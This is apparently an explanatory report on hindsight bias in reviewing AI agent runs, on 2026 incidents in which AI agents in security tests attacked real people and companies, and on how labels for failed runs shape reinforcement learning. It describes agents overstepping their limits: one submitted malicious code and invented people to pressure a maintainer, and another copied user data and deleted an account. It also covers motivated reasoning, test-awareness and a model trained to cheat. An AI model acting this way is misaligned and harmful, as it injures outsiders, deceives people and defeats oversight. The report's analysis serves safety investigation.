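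The note reversed up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the agent had migrated a database of 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but failed the run because of the note.

In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Longer investigations also tended to go with more reversals for these two Claude judges and fewer for the two open-weight judges, so more investigation does not reliably protect against these errors.

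A note asserting that the agent had made a particular kind of error swayed judges much more than one asking them to check for it. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to turn against a successful run than in favour of a failed one. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

The percentages do not apply directly to postmortems, because these notes were false and a postmortem usually begins with a true report that something went wrong. But incident reports often also include a guess about the cause. A team that wants an independent opinion should remove the line "agent error suspected" from the file and ask "did the agent take reasonable precautions?"

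A judge can also approve runs that contain serious mistakes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee company in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automated check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across the pooled batches, the check caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

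The main fault was in how the company used the judge's comments. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for mistakes about the state of an order, so the judge filed 113 of 114 such comments under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the scores had no effect on the result.

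The 18% therefore illustrates the danger of treating every run that finishes normally as a success, rather than measuring how well a language model can recognise a poor decision. In one test conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the order for dairy first, but an evaluation that looks only for crashes and broken rules would pass an agent that skipped this step.

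### Hiding the outcome from the reviewer

Telling reviewers to disregard what they know is easy but unreliable. The warning in the flood experiment made almost no difference. Models respond somewhat better. When Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts, the note reversed 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong ones, down from 30%. Nakayashiki likewise found that an instruction to judge decisions on prior information reduced but did not eliminate the harm from lessons written after bad luck.

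If the note carries no information, removing it works better than adding the instruction. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of runs without a note, and every note contradicts its verdict. With the rates above, the note lowers the judge's accuracy to about 72%, and the instruction raises it only to 78%.

Brown and colleagues object to hiding information from judges because earlier opinions are sometimes right. About a third of the helpful corrections in their experiment came from better investigation, such as a check the judge had skipped. A reviewer can keep much of this benefit by giving a verdict before seeing the outcome or anyone else's opinion, then looking at both and explaining any change. The first verdict stays on record, so others can see how much the reviewer changed it after seeing the outcome.

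Hiding the outcome is harder than deleting the sentence that reveals it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, studied tests that ask models to diagnose hospital patients. The designers of such tests usually build the cases from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. For 1,053 patients, Zhu and colleagues compared these cases with a version based mainly on the information available when the patient arrived. Four models chose from 50 groups of diagnoses:

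| What the model read | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Information from arrival | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of existing tests | 39.7% |
| Patient history written at discharge | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from all three versions left the gaps almost unchanged. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena", the black stools that internal bleeding can cause. Some of the gap may reflect information that was available on arrival, because the patient may have mentioned such symptoms then and the hospital data contained no notes of that conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

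A timeline that engineers write after an outage can reveal the outcome in the same way. It will probably mention a brief storage slowdown an hour earlier and leave out a dozen others that led to nothing. Deleting the word "outage" doesn't restore the omitted slowdowns. As in the substitution test, the reviewer should instead get the original records up to the moment of the decision. For the restart in the database example, that cutoff comes after the outage but before the restart destroyed the remaining records.

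Reviewers can guess the ending even from a carefully cut record if their team investigates only failures. Mixing in successful runs prevents this. In the closest experimental evidence, Kneer and Skoczeń showed people both endings of the same story. This made the outcome's effect on judgements of probability, recklessness and negligence small, although people still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. Almeida and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved similarly, but the effects remained large in Claude 2.1 and most of them grew in Llama 2. A team that uses model reviewers should therefore test this remedy on its own models by giving them identical decisions with different endings.

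Probability estimates are more useful if someone records them before the event. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes an early study in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of Nixon's forthcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. The researchers later asked them to recall their predictions. For events that had since happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. An engineer's memory of the expected outage rate can shift in the same way.

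But a recorded estimate helps only if the reviewer uses it. In the experiment that Almeida and colleagues repeated, both people and models wrote down a probability before learning the outcome, and the outcome still affected their later judgements. A reviewer who has a recorded rate of 1% should use that figure in the expected-value calculation rather than estimate the rate again after reading about the outage.

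Adding more model reviewers does not always solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less biased on several tests but still made errors, and that their errors tended to coincide. If all the reviewers overestimate the outage rate for the same reason, a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

### When the outcome is evidence

Outcomes can be real evidence about a decision, especially when the records are incomplete. Suppose the trajectory is missing, and the investigator knows only that the agent copies the data in 70% of migrations and that 1 copy in 100 is unreadable. Before hearing about the loss, the investigator should think there is a 30% chance that the agent skipped the copy. Bayes' rule shows how the loss changes that probability:

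P(skipped | lost) = P(lost | skipped) × P(skipped) / P(lost)

Data loss has a probability of 0.01 if the agent skipped the copy and 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, if it made one. The overall probability of a loss is therefore (0.01 × 0.3) + (0.0001 × 0.7), or 0.00307. This gives:

P(skipped | lost) = (0.01 × 0.3) / 0.00307 = 98%

The loss is strong evidence that the agent skipped the copy, because a loss is 100 times as likely without a copy as with one. If the investigator learned only that an outage had struck, the probability would stay at 30%, because outages are equally likely whether or not the agent made a copy. If the trajectory already shows that the agent skipped the copy, the loss is no further evidence of what the agent did. It is also no evidence of whether skipping was reasonable, provided the investigator knows what information the agent had.

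An outcome can also provide evidence about the odds. Suppose the agent had good reason to think there was a 95% chance that the outage rate was 0.1% and a 5% chance that it was 1%. Its average estimate was then 0.145%. At that rate, spending 2 units on a copy would prevent losses of only 1.4 units on average, so skipping it was a sound decision. After an outage, the probability that the true rate is 1% rises from 5% to 34%, and the average estimate rises to 0.41%. A copy would now prevent losses of about 4 units on average, so the agent should make one next time, even though skipping it the first time was not a misjudgment.

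That calculation assumes that the investigator would have looked at this migration whatever happened. Suppose instead that the company ran 1,000 migrations and the investigator hears only that at least one met an outage. At least one outage is 63% likely at the lower rate and almost certain at the higher one, so the report raises the probability of the higher rate only from 5% to about 8%. If the full records show that the other 999 migrations met no outage, the lower rate becomes almost certain, because the higher rate would have produced about ten outages.

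## How did investigators divide the blame for the 2026 agent incidents?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people and companies during security tests. In these tests, an agent tries to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. Most of the attacks were possible because the testers had left the agents connected to the real internet, on purpose or by mistake. Investigators had to decide how much of each failure came from that connection and how much from what the agent did with it.

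### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

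In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI attributed part of the failure to its own choices:

- It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.
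- In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training.
- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. The security team noticed unusual traffic afterwards.

UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It attributed the rest to the model, which pursued its goal persistently and turned to deception without being instructed to. Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the missing solution does not fully explain the behavior.

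The other runs allow a rough comparison between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. All the models had internet access, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Part of what looked like the environment in a later run was therefore the work of an earlier agent.

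UK AISI says it did not anticipate that agents would use their internet access against real people, or that the behaviour would be so severe. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled filters. As in the tort cases, whether the event was foreseeable depends on how generally one describes it. Few people would have predicted the invented colleagues, but an attack on some outside target was easier to foresee. A break-in by OpenAI's models at the company Hugging Face had become public on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in UK AISI's test. That left enough time to pause the testing programme, though not to redesign it.

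### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If that false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI by replaying the run.

The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another program generated fake tool responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately,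 they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the task's scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The number fell to 3 of 25 runs only when the researchers added a section that explicitly prohibited the attack.

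The attack continued without the false belief, so the belief was not a but-for cause of continuing. The missing prohibition was a cause in most runs, so the people who wrote the instructions share some of the responsibility. This does not excuse the model, because a careful person does not need to be told not to attack strangers. Three runs ignored the prohibition, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

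The replays also restarted from a point after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and made a first attempt, so they show only why it continued.

Järviniemi and colleagues had further reasons for rejecting the belief as an excuse. They listed 15 kinds of argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged all of them invalid. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Another was that a proper exercise would never involve a stranger, which assumes the attack was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them.

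In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers repeated their questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. But when a second model reviewed what the tools had returned, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". An agent that reaches a convenient belief by misreading its evidence has already made a misjudgment, so the belief does not excuse what it does next.

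The researchers knew that the maintainer was real when they listed the arguments, so hindsight may have made the arguments look worse than they were. This is less of a problem for the circular arguments, which would be invalid even if the maintainer had been simulated. Another difficulty is that everyone in a replay is simulated, so a model that suspects this is right. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 9% of these replays that its tools' responses might be simulated, which suggests that suspecting a simulation was seldom the reason it behaved badly.

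The researchers then ran a large version of the substitution test, comparing eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Most substitutes would therefore have avoided the most serious step. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its output in 89% of runs included a statement that its tools' responses were fake.

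### Where Anthropic and the institute disagree

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

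Investigators disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer models suspected this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. If so, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

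The best evidence for the training explanation comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released version of Mythos 5 scored 4. The comparison shows that training matters, but the extra exercises could also have taught the model to recognise tests. Neither organisation has separated the two explanations.

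Anthropic and UK AISI also measured different rates of misconduct. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's corresponding figures for delivering malicious code were 60%, 1% and 0.3%. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 was much the worst of the three in both sets of results, but the newer models look much safer in UK AISI's.

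### Four agents with a connection they should not have had

Anthropic's September assessment mainly concerns four incidents from its own security tests, which ran in environments that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as "closer to operational failures", because Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation. It withdrew that view in September. After replaying parts of the runs, questioning the models and examining their internal activity, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing the internet was simulated. It also said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.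 In about six weeks, Anthropic had shifted the main blame for the same runs from the environment towards the agent.

Claude did not cause the configuration error, so for Claude it was an exogenous shock. Whether Claude also misjudged depends on what it could tell about its situation, and when:

| Model | Sign that the target might be real | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | At action 81, it remarked that a public software library looked like the real internet | Decided one action later that it was simulated, and published a malicious package there around action 1,400 |
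| Internal research model | Around action 600, it tested whether the internet was real and found mixed signs | Decided that it was a replica and attacked outside systems, then stopped at action 1,238 after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | At action 1,820, it recognised a real website | Assumed that the site was part of the exercise, copied user data and deleted an account |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Around action 900, it noted that some machines might be unrelated to the exercise | Attacked one of them and continued until its budget ran out |

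Mythos 5 had the clearest warnings. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, they labelled 79% as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompt had told Mythos 5 that there was no internet. It was reasonable to give that statement some weight, but less as contrary evidence accumulated. If an agent starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, then sees five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should now think there is a 71% chance that the internet is real. Signs from one elaborate simulation would not be independent, but Mythos 5 had well over a thousand actions in which to check, and it never tested the question systematically.

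Replays suggest that recognizing the target might be real would have made little difference to whether Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replies admitting this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share of replays in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Adding one line that explicitly said the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

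Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This may help explain why UK AISI's clarifications, which were in a summary of past work, had so little effect.

In one follow-up conversation, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real and went ahead. Like the agent that didn't make a copy because outages are rare, it treated a small probability as zero. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger's system is a good reason to stop and ask. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite possible harm, Mythos 5 withdrew its admission that the target might be real in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

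Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real, but assumed it had permission because the company was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real therefore made little difference. The agent engaged with the site in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of those with a record showing a long-established business. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked who had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 acknowledged every time that nobody had. It could have reached that answer from the information it already had by asking itself the same question.

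When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In the recorded run, the model investigated and eventually stopped, which makes it look better, but judging it by that one ending would credit it for a decision it rarely makes.

Another shock came when the environment automatically shut down the model's assigned target, making the task impossible to complete. In replays where the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing the target. The operator could have prevented this attack by providing such an exit.

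The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software, and the agent tried seven more times. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident because of these attempts. The failed command counts strongly in the agent's favour, but the agent could still have done nothing until its budget ran out.

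Anthropic names the configuration error as the proximate cause and the models' misaligned behaviour as a second failure that the error exposed. It also criticises its own work as a developer, because its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution in scope. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and it now says it was a mistake to release the one trained without some early exercises in respecting limits.

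That decision, like an agent's, should be judged by what was known at the time. Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the other version much more usable. Its alignment tests showed a small decline, but within the usual variation. The later attacks do not prove that the choice was unreasonable. A stronger criticism is that more testing might have resolved the uncertainty before release, when the model was about to become more capable than its predecessors.

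Another developer had a very similar accident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access at the testing company Irregular and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Test designers can now foresee this confusion and avoid it by checking whether a made-up name is already in use.

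### Rogue agents or a careless developer?

In July 2026, models undergoing security tests at OpenAI compromised some of the company's infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot and stressed that the agents had worked around technical controls and that no human had directed their actions.

Critics put more weight on the company. The blog post *OpenAI Takes Initial Steps To Address Its Alignment Problems*, from Don't Worry About the Vase, blames both severe misalignment and "total failures of its infrastructure and supervision". The title of an earlier post on the blog alleges that OpenAI trained its models for months while they coordinated exploits on message boards. If so, OpenAI could have foreseen the incident from its own records.

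"Rogue agents" and "a careless developer" can both be accurate descriptions. Nobody ordered the attack, but someone may still have been able to prevent it. Training may connect the two explanations. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. This shows that a developer's training choices can produce such behaviour, but not that OpenAI's choices did.

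### What each party could have foreseen

The agent, the operator who ran the test and the developer who trained the model each had different information and different precautions available. On the published evidence, the cases divide roughly as follows:

| Case | Agent | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | Should have foreseen harm to the maintainer | Should have foreseen some attack on outsiders, but perhaps not the deception | Knew of milder recklessness, but not of this severity |
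| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Should have foreseen harm after repeated signs of reality | Should have checked the connection | Same as above |
| Anthropic, internal model | Should have allowed for a real internet, though its tests gave mixed results | Should have checked the connection and provided an exit | Could have tested impossible tasks |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Should have asked whether it had permission | Should have checked the connection and the fictional name | Could have tested ambiguous permission |
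| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Should have foreseen that the machines might be unrelated | Should have tested the abort command | Could have tested impossible tasks |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Should have foreseen harm to an outside company | Depends on what OpenAI's records showed | Depends on what OpenAI's records showed |

In its four cases, Anthropic was the developer and shared the operator's role with its partner, so the last two columns mostly describe different duties of the same company.

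The operators could usually have prevented the incidents more easily than anyone else. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures protect outsiders but do not change the model, so it may behave the same way for a customer without such controls.

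### Who should investigate?

In each case, an organisation with a stake in the answer led the main investigation. Anthropic would benefit from blaming a configuration error, and UK AISI would benefit from blaming the model. Both published findings against their own interests, which makes those findings more credible, but outsiders cannot check how either organisation chose what to examine.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has become the usual outside investigator. METR and the research group Redwood Research published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face incident. A root-cause investigation would also have to establish what OpenAI's staff knew and which precautions they rejected. Järviniemi and colleagues say UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement goes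 further by giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

METR's outside review of Anthropic's incidents led to new evidence before METR reported. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed. Those runs contained the early Opus 4.6 attack from January. But METR needs the consent of the companies it investigates, so a company that expects an unfavourable verdict can refuse access.

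## What does each way of labelling a failed run teach in training?

Developers often train an agent on its own past runs. The label on a failed run helps determine its score, or whether they use the run at all, so a mistaken label can change how the next version of the agent behaves.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its choices, according to this basic rule:

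change in parameters ∝ (G − b) × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

G is the run's return, and b is a baseline, usually the return the agent could expect from that situation. Training makes an action more likely if the run did better than the baseline and less likely if it did worse. As Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, a raw reward mixes the difficulty of a situation with the quality of the action. Subtracting the expected return removes the difficulty.

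The agent that copies the database in half of its migrations has an expected return of −6.1, which serves as the baseline. A run with a copy and no outage returns −2, which is 4.1 above the baseline, so training reinforces copying. A run with neither a copy nor an outage returns 0, which is 6.1 above the baseline, so training reinforces skipping even more. Only the rare run that skips the copy and has an outage, at 993.9 below the baseline, strongly discourages skipping.

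The score doesn't explain why the run failed. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a single score at the end of a run applies to thousands of earlier tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. An agent that skips the copy and then handles the outage perfectly gets the same penalty for both decisions.

### Three ways to score the lost database

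A trainer could count the full loss against the agent, label the runs hit by an outage "environment fault" and drop them, or replace each result with its expected value.

| Treatment | Average score without a copy | Average score with a copy | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the full loss | −10 | −2.2 | Copy, but the signal is noisy |
| Drop runs with an outage | 0 | −2 | Skip the copy |
| Use the expected value | −10 | −2.2 | Copy, if the estimated risk is right |

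Counting the full loss against the agent teaches the right lesson on average. But there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 runs without a copy include no outage, and skipping the copy would then look harmless. More data reduces this chance, to 5% with 300 such runs.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can distort even the average. It runs the same task several times and scores each run by subtracting a baseline, the group's average reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has 32 migrations, 16 of them without a copy. In 72% of groups no outage occurs, and every run without a copy scores +1. If an outage strikes one of those 16 runs, that run scores about −5.6, whether the loss is 1,000 units or a million.

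The 16 runs without a copy score a combined +16 when none of them meets an outage and about −2.8 when one does. At least one meets an outage in only 15% of groups, so on average training favours skipping the copy. *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training a coding agent, leaves out the division because it biases training according to how much a task's results vary.

Dropping the outage runs wrongly teaches the agent that making a copy wastes 2 units, however much data the trainer collects, because the remaining runs contain no outages. Repeating each outage run until it finishes normally has the same effect, because the repeat nearly always avoids the outage.

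Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Oh and colleagues derive a formula for the best policy under that penalty. By this formula, with a penalty weight of 1 unit, an agent that starts by copying in 70% of migrations would end up copying in 24% if the trainer drops outage runs, and in more than 99.9% if the trainer uses the correct averages.

Many trainers score runs only as pass or fail, which ignores the resources the copy uses. Under this scoring, migrations without a copy pass 99% of the time and those with one always pass. If the trainer drops the outage runs, both kinds of migration pass every time, and the agent has no reason to make a copy. A small penalty for long runs, such as the one in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, could then make skipping the copy score higher.

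Using the expected value teaches the right lesson in every run, but only if the estimate of the risk is good. As with the poker corrections, an estimate that is far too low would make every run reward skipping. A risk that nobody has listed counts as zero, which has the same effect as dropping the runs in which it occurs. Because the actual results no longer affect the scores, training won't reveal a bad estimate, and the trainer has to check it separately against outage records.

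### When dropping a run is harmless

Dropping every run with a shock does not affect the comparison between actions if the agent's action changes neither the chance of the shock nor the damage it does. Let N be an action's average result without a shock, q the probability of the shock, and D the damage the shock does. The action's true average is N − qD, and dropping the runs with a shock leaves only N. If q and D are the same for every action, this raises every average by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same.

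The database agent cannot change q, which is always 1%, but its choice determines whether D is 20 or 1,000 units. Dropping the outage runs removes the copy's expected benefit of 9.8 units (0.01 × 980) but keeps its cost of 2 units.

A power failure that stops the training computer before the agent has done anything meets both conditions. A power failure midway through the work may not, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, its successful runs take three hours, its failed runs take one, and crashes stop 10% of the remaining runs every hour. After the trainer drops the crashed runs, the success rate appears to be about 45%, so dropping them makes an approach that takes longer to succeed look worse than it is.

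Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for rewards. If conditions the agent cannot influence add a separate amount to the reward, the trainer can subtract that amount without changing which policy is best. Their motivating example is a mobile phone network, where the number of customers with poor service depends partly on the network's settings and partly on crowds and the weather.

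This method subtracts the effect of outside luck from the reward and keeps the run. It still would not work for the database, because the damage from the outage depends on whether there is a copy. It can also make the scores more variable if outside luck tends to offset the rest of the result.

### Accounting for the outage

A trainer can keep the outage runs and compare each one with what the agent could expect given that an outage occurred. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*. For the agent that copies half the time, the baseline becomes −511 in migrations with an outage and −1 in the others:

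| Run | Return | Score against the usual baseline | Score against a baseline that includes the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, no outage | −2 | +4.1 | −1 |
| Copied, outage | −22 | −15.9 | +489 |
| Skipped, no outage | 0 | +6.1 | +1 |
| Skipped, outage | −1,000 | −993.9 | −489 |

The usual baseline penalises an agent that made a copy and then hit an outage, while the new one credits it for limiting the damage. With either baseline, copying averages +3.9 and skipping the copy averages −3.9, which are the skill terms from the earlier calculation. But the new baseline roughly halves the variance of the scores.

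The benefit is larger when outside events are frequent. Mao and colleagues trained an agent to send incoming jobs to one of two servers. Choosing the shorter queue is the best policy, but a burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad. Accounting for the arrivals made the training signal 50 times less variable and raised the reward in tests by 33%.

They prove that such a baseline adds no bias if the agent's actions do not influence the outside events. If the actions do influence them, the baseline can hide the agent's part in causing those events, just as a replay that keeps the outage fixed can.

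Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, go further by calculating how other actions would have fared under the same recorded events. In their example, a sailor must choose a route before knowing the wind:

| Wind | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| East (49%) | 100 | 1 |
| West (51%) | 50 | 51 |
| Average duration | 74.5 | 26.5 |

A record of the wind shows how long both routes would take, whichever one the sailor chooses. The same method lets us learn about both choices from every migration. If a log contains 100 migrations with a copy and 100 without, the chance of having no outage to learn from falls from 37% to 13% when all 200 are used for both choices.

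For longer tasks, Sinclair and colleagues score an action by assuming that the agent will then know the future and make the best possible choices. This reduces noise but is too optimistic. Suppose the database agent can copy now or wait an hour and decide again, and any outage would come after that. Copying now costs 2.2 units. Waiting is scored at an average cost of 0.22, because an agent that knew the future would copy only if an outage was coming. An agent trained on those figures would keep waiting until it was too late to copy.

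Sinclair and colleagues show that this error is small in many resource allocation problems. In tests on records from a large cloud provider, their method was the only one that consistently beat the rules already in use, by 0.1% to 5%. They also warn that methods that filter out outside events produce policies that ignore demand, much as dropping outages produces an agent that ignores outages.

These methods need a record of the outside events. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) had an agent learn which later information to use. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. Once Megan's ability is known, the baseline can include it, because Alice did not cause it.

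They require that the later information not depend on the action being judged. "There was an outage" meets this condition, but "the data were lost" does not, because that depends on whether the agent made a copy. If the baseline took the loss into account, it would be −1,000 for a run that returned −1,000, and the agent would receive no penalty.

Some later researchers estimate the effects of actions and chance more directly, as Pan and Schölkopf did with their skill and luck terms. Li and colleagues instead used simulated alternatives to give each action its own credit, and proved that replacing the original rewards with these credits leaves the best policy unchanged.

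Developers of language-model agents have also begun to use later information, but not always in a way that meets the condition. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with a value estimator that can see test results and the final reward, though the agent cannot. This can reduce noise, but the agent's actions affect those results, so the estimator may also discount the consequences of a poor action.

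### What developers do with crashed and timed-out runs

Agents train in sandboxes, isolated computers where they can run code without harming anything else. Sandboxes crash, connections drop, and tests sometimes fail at random. Most developers in 2025 and 2026 retried or excluded runs that these faults spoiled. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system that removes failing servers and sends their work to working ones. *ClawGym II* (2026) excludes runs with explicit sandbox failures from both the baseline and the training update.

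*iCoder-27B* (2026) explains why excluded runs must also be left out of the baseline. Suppose that, of eight runs in a group, two pass, two fail and four crash. Without the crashed runs, GRPO scores the passes at +1 and the failures at −1. If the trainer counts the crashes as failures, it penalizes all four for a broken server. If it gives them the group's average instead, the variation shrinks artificially and the other runs' scores grow to ±1.41.

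Whether it is safe to exclude a failed run from training depends on when the fault occurs. *SWE-Master* excludes runs whose sandbox never started, which the agent could not have influenced. When a fault occurs partway through a run, an agent that saved its work or retried a failed call might have recovered. Excluding all such runs removes the reward for those habits, which the agent will need in real use. A trainer can exclude runs that failed because of faults in the training equipment, but still include planned faults in the task and score how well the agent handles them.

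It can be hard to tell whose fault a crash was. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that one agent searched every file on its machine for some text, reached a special system file, and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's core. A rule that excuses every crash would have excused this agent, even though its search triggered the bug.

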